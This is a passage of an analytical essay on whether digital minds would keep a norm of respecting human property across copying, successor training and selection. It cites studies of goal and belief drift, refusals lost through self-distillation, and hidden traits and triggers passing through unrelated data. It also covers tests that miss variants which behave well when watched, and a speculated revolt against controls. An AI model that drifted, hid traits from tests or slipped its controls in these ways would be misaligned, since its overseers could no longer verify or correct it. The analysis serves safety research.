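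Models without personas can change their answers a good deal. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5's stated position had shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. Reading long political texts had less effect, with shifts ranging from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok 4.

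Geng and colleagues also had the models choose actions that implied a position. After debate, Claude's actions had shifted in 40% of cases, a much higher rate than for its stated beliefs, so interviewing digital minds about the protective norm could miss a good part of any drift. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs moved in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew longer. But the researchers chose safety questions on which two models already disagreed, and views on such questions are probably easier to shift than a firmly trained prohibition. Some of the switching may also be noise, like the noise in surveys that makes people look less stable than they are.

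In a third experiment, reported in *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise profit for a fictional investment fund, then sent them news and messages pressing them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its goal, while every newer model held to it almost perfectly.

The researchers then had the newer models continue from GPT-4o-mini's record, in which it had already drifted from the goal. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B kept drifting. Versions that reasoned at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In another test, Menon and colleagues let a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, as if their own record outweighed the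 new instruction.

This matters for resets, because an operator who restores the original mind and then gives it the previous instance's notes, so that it can continue the job, may pass on the drift as well. Stronger models have since replaced most of the ones in these three studies, and the newer agents in the trading experiment resisted direct pressure better than the old one. None of the studies tested a model that learns permanently from its work, as the digital minds in the running case probably would.

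### What copying throws away

Some of the ways people pass on values can repair commitments as well as lose them. For example, a child who learns from several independent elders can follow the majority when one elder is mistaken. An exact digital copy has only one source, so it can't make this comparison. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests taking majority votes among minds with slightly different experience. Such a vote can correct random drift that begins after copying, but not an error that was in the original.

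Copying also removes each new generation's chance to decide whether to accept what it inherits. Amish teenagers decide whether to be baptized and novices decide whether to take vows, and some say no. In 1965, politically active American parents who opposed federal action on school integration often did not pass that view on to their children. This was a loss for the parents, but it helped weaken the opposition. Perfect copies of the parents would have kept opposing it.

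Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognize the danger and suggest that a good institution might resist every change except those from sources it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. But their precautions against drift reverse the direction of human succession. Among people, newcomers judge what their elders hand down, whereas when fresh copies of an old mind supervise experienced ones, the final judgment reflects the oldest views. If the people who wrote the protective norm forgot to say whether it covers an emulated human, a judge restored from their time would probably share the oversight, unless they had told it that it could extend the norm.

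## What happens when a successor is trained instead of copied

Exact copying preserves a commitment only while an operator keeps using the same mind. To get a more capable one, developers usually train a new model. They teach it to predict an enormous amount of text, then train it further to behave as they want. If the new model differs from the old one in size or design, it can't reuse the old one's stored numbers, so anything that passes between them has to go through training data.

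Older models now write much of that data. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, reports documented cases in which models produced over 98% of the data used for alignment, the stage of training that shapes behaviour. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that web pages also contain more and more model-written text, so a chain of models learning from earlier models can form without anyone planning it.

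### Ten generations of self-training

Models that learn from the output of earlier models often get worse with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, studied this decline as a transmission chain like those psychologists run with people. They used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two language models that are small by current standards. Each has about seven billion parameters, the stored numbers that determine how a model behaves.

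In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those passages, and this copy wrote the passages for the next generation. Every copy therefore started out identical, and only the text passed from one generation to the next.

After ten generations, the rarest quarter of sentence patterns kept 32% of their original variety and the most common quarter kept 88%. Patterns that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared after about four generations on average, while basic grammatical patterns lasted nearly nine. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, but the far more common "went" survived to the tenth.

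Guo and colleagues measured how consistently similar meanings took similar grammatical forms. The starting text made little difference in the end. The score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 in chains that began with ordinary text, and from 0.52 to 0.33 in chains that began with perfectly regular text. The models moved towards what they were already inclined to produce, like the people who turned every pattern of bars into a straight line. Discarding a random 30% of the passages in each generation did not help. The score stayed at 0.48 when another model rated the passages on tasks such as answering questions and summarising, and the researchers kept the best 70%.

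This experiment measured language structure, not values. If commitments behave similarly, the general rule against taking human property would probably survive because it would come up often. Its rarely used clauses, such as one about patients whose brains a hospital has preserved, would be more likely to disappear.

### Bad copies and outdated ones

A model can also copy something perfectly after it has stopped being true. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, puts both problems into one formula. Let q be the share of facts that a generation has right, φ the chance that fresh human data supply a fact, σ the chance that copying transmits it, and u the chance that the fact changes before the next generation. Then

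q' = φ + (1 - φ) σ (1 - u) q.

This has the same form as the earlier formula for recruits from outside, with fresh data as the recruits. The resting level is

φ / (1 - (1 - φ) σ (1 - u)).

Without fresh data, φ is zero, so the resting level is also zero. A lineage that learns only from itself eventually loses everything unless copying is perfect and nothing changes.

Le first tested simple programs that predict each word from the two before it, using Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. After twelve generations of learning only from their own output, the programs kept about a fifth of the rarer words. For Darwin's book, that means they kept an average of about 87% at each handover. The programs kept 49% of the rarer words when fresh human text made up 10% of each generation's training data, and 86% when it made up half.

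He then tested OPT-125m, a language model with only 125 million parameters, on facts about where 2,000 imaginary people lived. In some lineages every generation started from the original model, and in others it continued from its predecessor's parameters. The table shows averages for the sixth to tenth generations when 30% of the training data were fresh.

| Chance that a fact changes per generation | Original model each time: right / outdated | Predecessor's parameters: right / outdated |
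|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% / 0% | 65% / 0% |
| 10% | 18% / 3% | 50% / 8% |
| 40% | 12% / 8% | 28% / 21% |

Models that inherited parameters knew more but also gave more outdated answers. Both tests measure knowledge. Unlike a fact, a commitment may be something its authors want to keep the same when the world changes, but their instructions for applying it can still go out of date. For example, an edition that had perfectly copied the practice of paying humans in electricity would keep doing so after computing power became more valuable.

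How developers select the training text also matters. When Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output that the model rated most likely, 5% of rare words survived, compared with 57% when he kept a random half. Keeping the likeliest text resembles following the majority in a community, which protects common customs at the expense of rare ones.

### Inheritance as a lottery

Gilestro describes the same loss with a standard model from population genetics. A new model learns from a limited sample of its predecessor's output, and a rare item may be missing from that sample by chance. Rare surnames die out in small villages for the same reason. Let H be the diversity of a population, meaning the chance that two randomly chosen items differ. If each generation learns from n samples of the last one, the expected diversity after t generations is

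H(t) = H(0) × (1 - 1/n)^t.

Adding fresh real data to every generation stops the decline. If each generation trains on m real samples and a much larger number of inherited ones, diversity settles at about 2m / (2m + 1) of its original level. One real sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity, and ten preserve 95%. Gilestro concludes that diversity depends on the number of real samples, not their share of the training data.

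Keeping overall diversity is much easier than keeping one particular rare item. If the item makes up a share p of the real data, the chance that at least one of m samples contains it is

1 - e^(-mp).

If an item appears once in 10,000 samples on average, adding 10,000 real samples per generation gives a 63% chance of including it, and adding 30,000 gives a 95% chance. Even then, the new model may not learn it from a single example. Real data also protect only the subjects they cover. In one simulation, real samples aimed at a single topic preserved about half of its rare items, while the same number spread over ten topics preserved 7%.

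Gilestro tested the remedy of mixing in real data, using simulations and small neural networks. One network started out drawing thirty kinds of handwritten digit. After fifteen generations without real data it drew only one, but with about 10% real data it kept all thirty. He also worked with language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but only to study the effects of merging several models into one. Nobody has shown that a few real samples would keep a large language model's values from drifting.

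If the remedy works for values, the drafters of the protective norm could write worked cases, store them unchanged and add them to the training data of every edition. They should write more cases for the clauses that rarely come up. The cases have to come from the original drafters, because in the simulations a population that adopted its own degraded output as its standard never recovered what it had lost. Gilestro cites a finding that about 250 documents can give a model a rare behaviour, whether it has 600 million or 13 billion parameters. A small set of cases might therefore be enough, but a saboteur might also be able to insert an exception with a set that small.

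### Values from one release to the next

AI companies have replaced their models many times, so researchers can compare the values of successive releases. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 language models questions based on human values surveys, 150,000 times each. They mapped the answers to Schwartz's ten values and compared them with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey.

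In the GPT, Qwen and Llama families, later models were more consistent in their own answers than earlier ones, but the average answer kept shifting between releases. Stimulation, the wish for novelty and excitement, was the top value for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5. The second was self-direction for GPT-3.5-turbo, universalism for GPT-4o and hedonism for GPT-5.

GPT-5 and GPT-3.5-turbo both put stimulation first, but this does not show that GPT-5 got its values from GPT-3.5-turbo. Nine of the twelve leading commercial models in the comparison, from four companies, also put stimulation first. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, two small models from different companies with 3 billion parameters each, had the same top three values in the same order. Unrelated models agree so often that agreement between a model and its successor is weak evidence of inheritance, just as a parent and child sharing a religion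 is weak evidence when nearly every family in their country shares it. Companies also change their training methods on purpose, so some of the change in values between a model and its successor is not drift.

The study measures the values that models state in surveys, and its models range from a few billion parameters to some of the largest of their time. Its results suggest that answers that hardly vary within one release can still change in the next, so even very thorough testing of one release would reveal little about its successor.

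### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A model can also shape its successor by writing the instructions the successor will follow. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six large commercial models started with no standing instructions and could write their own, test them in conversations and replace them with a new version. Each version left a message for the next. Each model did three runs in which it could do whatever it liked, three in which it had to make itself better and three in which it had to make itself happier, for 54 runs in all.

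Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version. Helpfulness fell just short of this. The models differed more on safety, which Grok-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 adopted as a value but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not in any of its nine runs. No model wrote down a value that favoured deception or seeking power.

Individual values were less secure within a run. Stroganov tracked words for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty, and in 22 of the 54 runs at least one of these groups appeared in one version but was missing from a later one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost some by cutting its instructions from 269 words to eight. When models pursued their own happiness, 31% of versions mentioned the user, compared with 99% when they were trying to improve. Mentions of people in general did not fall in the same way.

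These results are about stated values, and the models' parameters never changed. One GPT-4o run kept its vocabulary of shared values through 101 versions. But a judge could not reliably tell the answers under a new version from those under the old one in any of the 20 comparisons that Stroganov sampled from GPT-4o's improvement runs. The stability probably came from the underlying model, since every model Stroganov could test without self-written instructions resembled its own later versions more than those of other models. We can therefore learn little from repeated rewriting of instructions about what would happen if each version trained the next.

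In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek and Di Gennaro (2026) changed the parameters of Qwen3 and Phi-4 models by training them to imitate the answers they would have given with extra information, such as feedback. The resulting model then became the teacher for the next round. The models refused harmful requests at first but gradually stopped, even though the feedback was harmless. In some cases, harmless training questions were enough to cause this.

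Refusing harmful requests is closer to the protective norm than rare words or survey answers, because it is something a model does and its developers want to keep it. The experiment shows that a lineage can lose such a behaviour through unrelated training. The researchers used a search method to find harmless questions that had this effect, so we can't infer from the result how often ordinary training would do the same.

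### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

Values can also pass to a successor when nobody intends it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the animal and trained a "student" model on the numbers, and the student became more likely to name the same animal as its favourite. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the effect as reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and Cloud and colleagues also found it in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

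Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models that began training with different random starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that transfer requires teacher and student to share starting weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not pass between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. The Qwen student chose dogs 10.1% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred dogs, and 5.2% afterward.

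Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for weaker effects by training many more students under different settings. They used very small models, with 160 million to about a billion parameters. The table shows the share of students that came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group did. In every row, chance would rarely produce a share above about 4%.

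| How teacher and student are related | Students above every control | Typical gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting numbers, training text in another order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting numbers, training text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting numbers and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

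The gains are in percentage points of probability, and the first four rows compare versions of the Pythia model. Transfer between unrelated models does happen, but it is usually so weak that a smaller experiment could easily miss it. Tang and colleagues also found that some models were good teachers but poor students. They saw transfer without LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, so LoRA can't fully explain the effect.

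A student may also pick up a trait that differs from its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher with a favourite colour such as emerald sometimes shifted its student more strongly towards a related answer than towards the teacher's own. This is low fidelity in the sense used for families, as when a child joins a denomination similar to the parents' instead of the same one.

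Students can pick up more than simple preferences this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students acquired hidden triggers and skills from unrelated data, including letter counting, where accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested students that received only the teacher's scores for their answers and never saw its writing. Students picked up the teacher's trait in 17 of 48 experimental set-ups. Developers who use an old model to grade a new one could therefore pass on some of its traits, even if the new model never sees the old model's writing.

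*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* comes closest to testing a preference handed down a long line of successors. Researchers gave a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model a preference for owls, then trained each generation on number sequences written by the one before. As in the chains of Guo and colleagues, every student was a fresh copy of the same base model. All three lineages still expressed the preference at the tenth generation, but one student from that generation showed it only with the standard instructions used in its training, not with blank ones. That student still carried the preference in some form, because adding its internal changes to the untrained model made that model favour owls even with blank instructions.

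Some evidence of long inheritance also comes from outside the laboratory. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined twelve public models descended from two small models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. All twelve still wrote with DeepSeek-R1's characteristic grammatical patterns after further training by other developers. This similarity in style doesn't show that they shared DeepSeek-R1's values.

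### Which human rates apply to trained successors

The closest human comparison to training a successor is the rate at which parents pass a commitment to their children. In both cases a learner rebuilds the commitment from a limited sample, and the loss depends on the number of handovers, not the number of years. Among the Amish, 85% of children join the church. If each handover kept that share, half the commitment would be gone after about four. That would take about four years if developers trained a new successor every year, and about four months if they trained one every month.

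Family transmission rates run from about 50% for British religion to 99% for Hindu identity in India, and the reasons for that range also apply to models. Storm and Voas separated the influence of parents from that of the surrounding culture. For a new edition, the surrounding culture is the text it learns from before anyone teaches it a particular norm. If that text strongly supports human property, the new edition may respect property whatever its predecessor did. In the American panel, parents also passed on party loyalties more faithfully than general attitudes, much as common sentence patterns outlasted rare ones in the models.

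Tang and colleagues found that a student model picked up far more from its teacher when the two started from the same parameters than when they were unrelated. This is something like the genetic part of family resemblance, and it is another reason to think human rates of passing on values are too high for a successor with a new design.

The yearly rates for vows and pledges measure how long one holder keeps a commitment, so they are wrong for a handover and more relevant to a single instance that keeps learning at work. The very low rate for Benedictine abbeys doesn't fit a handover either, because abbeys replace their members gradually, while developers may replace every running copy with a new version in a week.

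Developers also have an advantage over parents, because they can test a successor and refuse to release it. Suppose that 90% of newly trained successors hold the norm, and that a test catches nine in ten of the rest and never rejects a good one. Of every 100 successors, 90 good ones and one bad one would pass, so about 99% of those released would hold the norm. If failures were independent, the chance that the norm survives ten handovers would rise from 35% to about 90%. But the test might catch far fewer than nine in ten. In the owl experiment, a test with blank instructions would have missed the preference, and tests could miss a successor's willingness to take human property in the same way.

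## What digital copying makes stronger

Even with a perfect test before release, the protective norm remains vulnerable afterwards. Operators will copy some minds more often than others, owners will change the minds they own, and the minds will learn as they work. Similar forces act on people, but slowly or on only a few at a time.

### How a small advantage spreads

Selection changes human values slowly because families need decades to multiply. The Amish have grown eightyfold since 1900, very fast for a human community, yet they are still only about 0.1% of the American population. In *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that cultures hardly ever die any more, and that the main selection pressure left on them is differences in birth rates, which take centuries to have much effect.

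An operator can copy a digital mind as soon as there is hardware to run it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that population changes taking humans several centuries could then happen within part of one human lifetime.

Suppose that one digital mind in 10,000 lacks the protective norm, and that minds of this variant multiply 5% faster than the others in each round of copying. The ratio of variants to other minds starts at 1 to 9,999 and grows by 5% a round:

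ratio after n rounds = (1 / 9,999) × 1.05^n.

The variant makes up half of the population when the ratio reaches 1, which takes

n = ln(9,999) / ln(1.05) = 189 rounds.

| Variant's share of all minds | Rounds needed | At 30 years a round | At one round a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 2,800 years | 1.8 years |
| 50% | 189 | 5,700 years | 3.6 years |
| 99% | 283 | 8,500 years | 5.4 years |

People who watched only the variant's share would notice little for the first half of this time. With weekly rounds, the variant would take almost two years to reach 1% and less than two more to reach half. Starting with fewer variants would delay this only slightly. If only one mind in a million lacked the norm at the start, the variant would need 94 more rounds to reach half.

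The size of the advantage matters far more. Respecting human property could slow a mind's growth. If minds that follow this norm pay 5% of their output to humans and spend the rest on hardware for new copies, a variant that pays nothing can make about 5% more copies each round. But humans might need much less than 5%. In the compromise that Shulman and Bostrom describe, humans get 0.01% of resources. If that share were all the norm cost, the variant would need about 92,000 rounds to become half the population, or nearly 1,800 years of weekly copying. The full cost would probably be higher, since minds that follow the norm would also pass up chances to take what humans already own.

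Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains why even a modest advantage could decide which minds survive. As long as a skilled emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, somebody can profit by making another copy. More copies push wages down and rents up until each copy earns just enough to keep running. A slightly more productive lineage can then outbid the others for hardware, and they can no longer afford to run. Shulman made a similar case about intelligent software in general in a 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

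The same competition could also produce new variants. Shulman expects that some changes to an emulation's software would make it more productive but also more likely to go insane or change its values. Owners who refused these changes would fall behind those who accepted them. Bostrom and Shulman warn that without regulation, whatever reproduces best in the very short run would override the values of governments and voters.

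### What would hold selection back

Shulman and Bostrom argue for limits on copying by imagining that people could pour garden debris into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Societies would soon restrict reproduction, perhaps by making parents post a bond to cover a child's needs or by issuing permits under a quota. They think that if such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds. Limiting the total number of minds would not be enough to protect the norm, because the variant could still outbid everyone else if permits went to the highest bidder. The rule would have to fix how many copies each lineage may make, or refuse permits to minds that fail a test for the norm.

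Shulman doubts that one country could keep such limits for long. If economies of emulations doubled every few weeks, a country that banned the most productive kinds might soon be at the mercy of one that allowed them. He therefore thinks only some form of global governance could control selection. Rival powers might trust each other enough to set one up if they formed joint inspection teams, with copies of minds from every power. The inspectors would send only short, public messages and regularly return to a saved state, so they could not carry secrets home. But the inspectors' own values must not change, so this plan can protect a norm only after its designers have largely solved the problem of preserving values.

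Taxing every mind, whatever its values, might also slow drift. If a government collects the humans' 5% this way, a variant that drops the norm saves nothing and so loses its advantage. The tax lasts only while the minds that collect it stay loyal.

How the government pays out the money also matters. Shulman and Bostrom find that rapid copying would quickly exhaust a universal basic income that included digital minds. Equal payments would shrink towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which is less than a human needs. A government that spent money where it did the most good would fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. Payments per head would also reward whoever made the most copies, so selection would favour prolific minds over productive ones. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that such a scheme would need either special treatment for humans or limits on copying.

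According to *AGI and Lock-in*, selection among values would mostly stop if AI systems were equally good at useful intermediate goals, such as earning money or building factories, whatever their final goals were. This is plausible for skill, since a mind that cares about humans could run a mine as well as one that doesn't. But caring for humans would still use resources that the other mind could reinvest. A mind that cared only about humans in the distant future could reinvest everything now and help them later, but one that cared about humans who need food this month would have to spend some of its resources now.

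The same report also argues that selection matters much less once one coalition dominates, because no new technology would plausibly favour some values enough for a powerless group to overtake the coalition. If holders of the norm controlled nearly all the hardware, they could refuse to rent any to variants. They wouldn't need to catch every variant, because deleting just under 5% of them in each round would cancel a 5% advantage, provided inspectors could recognise variants that behave well whenever they are watched.

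### Copies that make the same mistake

If five elders are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, a learner who follows the majority is misled only 0.86% of the time. Five identical copies that have seen the same evidence are all wrong at the same time, so a learner who follows their majority is misled 10% of the time, and adding more copies doesn't lower that rate.

Suppose 1,000 digital minds must each decide whether a patient whose brain a hospital has preserved still owns her house, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, about 100 will be wrong and the other 900 can overrule them. Identical minds make the same number of mistakes on average, but there is a 90% chance that all of them are right and a 10% chance that all of them are wrong, in which case the patient loses her house and none of them objects.

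*AGI and Lock-in* proposes majority votes among minds with slightly different experience. These would do better, but how much better depends on what the minds still have in common. Suppose five minds from different makers each err 10% of the time, and that in 2% of cases they all make the same mistake because they learned from the same text. Their majority is then wrong about 2.5% of the time, nearly three times as often as if they were independent, and most of its errors are the shared ones. Minds from different companies may share mistakes more often than that, since unrelated language models often profess the same top values.

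Shared weaknesses also help anyone who wants to change the minds' values. A swindler who fools one person learns only a little about fooling the next, but Bostrom and Shulman note that someone with an exact copy of a digital mind could experiment on it until they found a psychological weakness, perfect an attack, and then use it on every other copy. They add that attackers would have more to gain than in ordinary wars, because taking over a population of digital minds leaves the hardware intact and working for the attacker, whereas massacring a country's people destroys what they would have produced.

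It is also harder to estimate how often a norm is lost by observing identical minds. If a million independent minds all kept the norm for ten years, that would be ten million years of evidence that the loss rate was tiny. If they were identical copies that could all fail for the same reason, the evidence would be roughly equivalent to observing one mind for ten years. Copies with a 26% chance each year of losing the norm together would still have a 5% chance of keeping it for all ten years.

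### Changes that reach every copy

Someone who controls the stored version of a digital mind can edit it and replace every running instance within days. No parent or abbot has ever been able to change the values of a whole people at once. Parents can teach only their own children, who may refuse to listen. Benedictine abbeys governed themselves, so the reformers at Melk and Bursfelde had to win over other houses one at a time, and Ulrich Stalder could neglect only Engelberg.

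For example, the company that runs the mining minds might find that the protective norm stops it from mining a rich deposit under a town. Its managers could rewrite the norm to exclude minerals, and every mining mind in the world would follow the new version. This would be drift, even though it was deliberate, unless the norm's founders had given the company the right to amend it.

Suppose anyone who controls digital minds has a 1% chance each year of deciding to abandon the norm. If 100 independent owners each control an equal share of the minds, about 37% of the minds will probably still hold the norm after a century. If one owner controls them all, there is a 37% chance that all of them still hold it and a 63% chance that none do. The expected loss is the same, but with 100 owners, humans could move their property to where minds still respected it, and the owners who kept the norm could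 press the others to restore it.

Requiring several people to agree would help a single population of minds. If a change needed the consent of three out of five independent custodians, each with the same 1% chance of wanting it in a given year, the chance of a change would fall to about 1 in 100,000 a year. Real custodians would be less independent, since the same government could pressure all five.

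Bostrom and Shulman propose that an earlier saved version of a mind should evaluate later changes after seeing their effects, with the power to veto them. If someone gives a mind a new motive without foreseeing a drawback, the altered mind may refuse to go back because it now wants to keep that motive. The saved version doesn't have the new motive, so it lacks that reason to defend the change. But an owner who wanted to avoid the veto could delete or edit the saved version, so someone other than the owner would have to store it.

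Central control can also help preserve a norm. An owner who discovers that minds have drifted can restore the original version everywhere, whereas monastic reformers needed decades to spread stricter observance. Shulman suggests that copies of one trusted mind could staff an entire army, police force and civil service, with each copy replaced by a fresh one before its views could change. He notes that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian state. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several groups in society jointly control any AI security force, to prevent a coup. They point out that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either regulate this or give up one person, one vote.

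### A few clans instead of billions of individuals

Human populations hold many versions of a value at once, partly because no two people are alike. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to reduce this variety sharply, because strong competition would make most emulations copies of roughly the thousand humans best suited to the work. He calls all the copies of one person a clan. A reader on Overcoming Bias quotes him as expecting a few clans to dominate each occupation, as a few firms now dominate each kind of product.

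Shulman thinks competition would favour even more closely bound groups, which he calls superorganisms. Their members are related emulations who will sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. Such a group could save a worker's state at her most productive moment, make a copy for each short job, and delete the copy when the job ended. It could also teach thousands of copies by different methods and use the best performer as the template for the next generation. Workers who cared about their own survival would resist deletion, so groups whose members accepted it would be cheaper to run.

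Choosing templates this way could change a population's values by accident. An operator who picks the best mining engineer also copies that engineer's views on human property. If 5% of the candidates lack the norm and the operator doesn't test for it, there is a 5% chance that the entire workforce will lack it. An operator who instead chose a separate template for each of 20 occupations would have a 64% chance of losing the norm in at least one, but almost no chance of losing it in all of them.

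Low variety among digital minds offers some protection against selection, which can act only on differences. If every mind is an exact copy and operators reset them often, there may be no variant to outgrow the rest. The danger is then greatest when an operator replaces the template. But variants appear all the time when instances keep learning and operators copy the experienced ones.

Hanson disputes Shulman's picture in *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias). Copies that adapt to different tasks may have no easy way of merging what they have learned into one mind, so a group that relies on a single template would innovate less. The copy that is best on average may also be worse at each task than a specialist. He observes that the parts of an organism or the members of a small team share values closely, while members of a species or nation share them much less. He doubts that values can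 easily be separated from the rest of a large mind, so finding and removing differences between its parts could take a lot of effort. He thinks property, contracts and trade can easily provide most of the gains from cooperation. If he is right, digital populations would keep more variety than Shulman expects, which would make a single shared mistake less likely but give selection more to act on.

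Selecting a few people to copy also weakens comparisons with ordinary humans. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) criticised Hanson's book on emulations for inferring that copies of humans will behave as humans typically do, and asked why employers wouldn't copy the most robot-like people instead. The loss rates for British churchgoers or Catholic nuns describe people whom nobody chose for their willingness to work long hours for subsistence pay. A person chosen that way might keep promises unusually well, or might care about little besides work.

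### Hanson on selection, variety and drift

Hanson's analysis of digital minds comes from a worry about human culture. People can try a new tool without their neighbours, but they can't easily change a norm alone. Norms therefore improve mainly when whole cultures compete and the less successful ones shrink or copy the others. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his condition for this to work, that cultures need enough variety and selection pressure relative to how fast their environment changes and how fast they drift internally.

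He thinks humans no longer meet this condition for norms. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into one global elite culture. He sees falling birth rates as a result, and expects a shrinking population to eventually stop innovating, after a little more than half a century's worth of progress at past rates. Digital minds could replace the missing workers if they arrive in time, so he asks in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* whether their cultures would have the same problem.

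| | Humans now, compared with a few centuries ago | Digital minds, allowing for their faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among cultures | Much weaker, because health, wealth and peace keep nearly every culture alive | Much stronger, because wages fall to subsistence and poverty, disease and war can destroy a culture |
| Variety of cultures | Much lower | Cheap travel, communication and dense cities reduce it, while groups that handle the transition differently add to it |
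| Internal drift | Much faster | Naturally about the same as ours |

The clearest improvement he expects is in selection. He also hopes for some new variety during the transition. On Overcoming Bias, he calls himself "a bit more optimistic" about solving cultural drift if human-level AI or emulations arrive before the present civilisation falls.

Hanson uses "drift" to mean change that makes a culture worse at surviving and growing, which differs from the definition used here. On Memetics (2024) objects to his usage because drift in biology means change without selection, whereas the ideas that lower birth rates are spreading because they are good at spreading, much as parasites do.

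These differences matter for the protective norm because selection favors cultures that grow, whether or not they keep their founders' promises. A norm that makes digital minds give up resources to humans slows their growth, so the stronger selection that Hanson sees as a remedy for human cultural drift could remove the norm. Selection might instead preserve it if respecting human property gave digital minds some advantage, such as being able to trust one another. Hanson thinks ordinary protections could shelter the weak in this way, since the strong would need the same institutions to keep peace among themselves.

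One of Hanson's readers asked whether poverty, disease and war would be easy to prevent in a virtual world. Disease probably would be, but poverty is harder to prevent because, in Hanson's argument, it comes from the price of hardware, which minds must pay however pleasant their virtual surroundings are. Hanson says wages would fall only if regulation allows it, so how much selection occurs depends on the limits on copying.

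Another reader pointed out that digital minds would have to worry about drift too. A mind unsure whether its improved successors would share its goals might refuse to build them, which would reduce the number of risky handovers. But this helps only if the minds decide when to build successors. Under strong competition, a mind that refused to build successors would lose business to minds that built them.

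Hanson expects humans to impose strong controls on digital minds at first. These controls might also hold selection back, since they could prevent the minds from forming their own cultures. He regards the controls as a neglected downside of AI safety efforts, because human and digital culture would both keep drifting, in his sense, until the minds revolted, and the revolt might go badly for humans.

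## Putting the numbers together and deciding what they justify

Suppose the running case lasts thirty calendar years and its digital minds think 100 times faster than people, though some forecasters expect digital minds to think thousands of times faster. To estimate how many of the minds will still respect human property at the end, we need to choose a reference class, a clock and a loss rate, then account for selection and state a range.

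### Picking a reference class

The table extends the main human rates to 30 and 3,000 years, assuming that each stays constant.

| Commitment | What the rate measures | Yearly loss rate | Left after 30 years | Left after 3,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churchgoing, practising Britons | One person's habit | 7.7% | 10% | almost none |
| National constitution | A document staying in force | 3.8% | 32% | almost none |
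| Religion in British families | One handover from parents to children | 2.3% | 50% | almost none |
| Basic value, Dutch adults | One person's priorities | 1.9% | 57% | almost none |
| Amish church membership | One handover of a demanding way of life | 0.5% | 85% | almost none |
| Catholic religious life | Official departures from a vow | 0.3% | 91% | 0.01% |
| Benedictine abbey | Closure for any reason | 0.18% | 95% | 0.5% |
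| Benedictine abbey | Internal failure | 0.058% | 98% | 18% |
| Hindu identity in India | Keeping a religious label | 0.03% | 99% | 37% |

Following the protective norm requires sacrifice. Hindu identity in India is a poor comparison despite its low loss rate, because people can keep the label without doing anything. Which of the other comparisons fits best depends on what holds the norm. A single instance that keeps learning resembles a nun who has taken vows, a series of trained versions resembles a family, and the company that trains and runs them resembles an abbey.

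The abbeys' rate of internal failure is the lowest in the table for any demanding commitment, so it is the figure most favourable to the norm. It is probably too favourable, because it misses abbeys that neglected their Rule without closing. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*, a post about how charities should spend over time, infers a failure rate of around 0.5% a year for institutions, nearly nine times the abbeys' rate. Even that may miss most of the drift. A commenter on the post points out that many institutions have lasted for centuries only by changing their values wholesale, and that the Catholic Church now promotes quite different things than it did in the eleventh century.

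### Thirty years or three thousand

At 100 times human speed, thirty calendar years are 3,000 subjective years. If λ is the loss rate per subjective year, s the speed-up and T the number of calendar years, the share of holders left is

e^(-λ × s × T).

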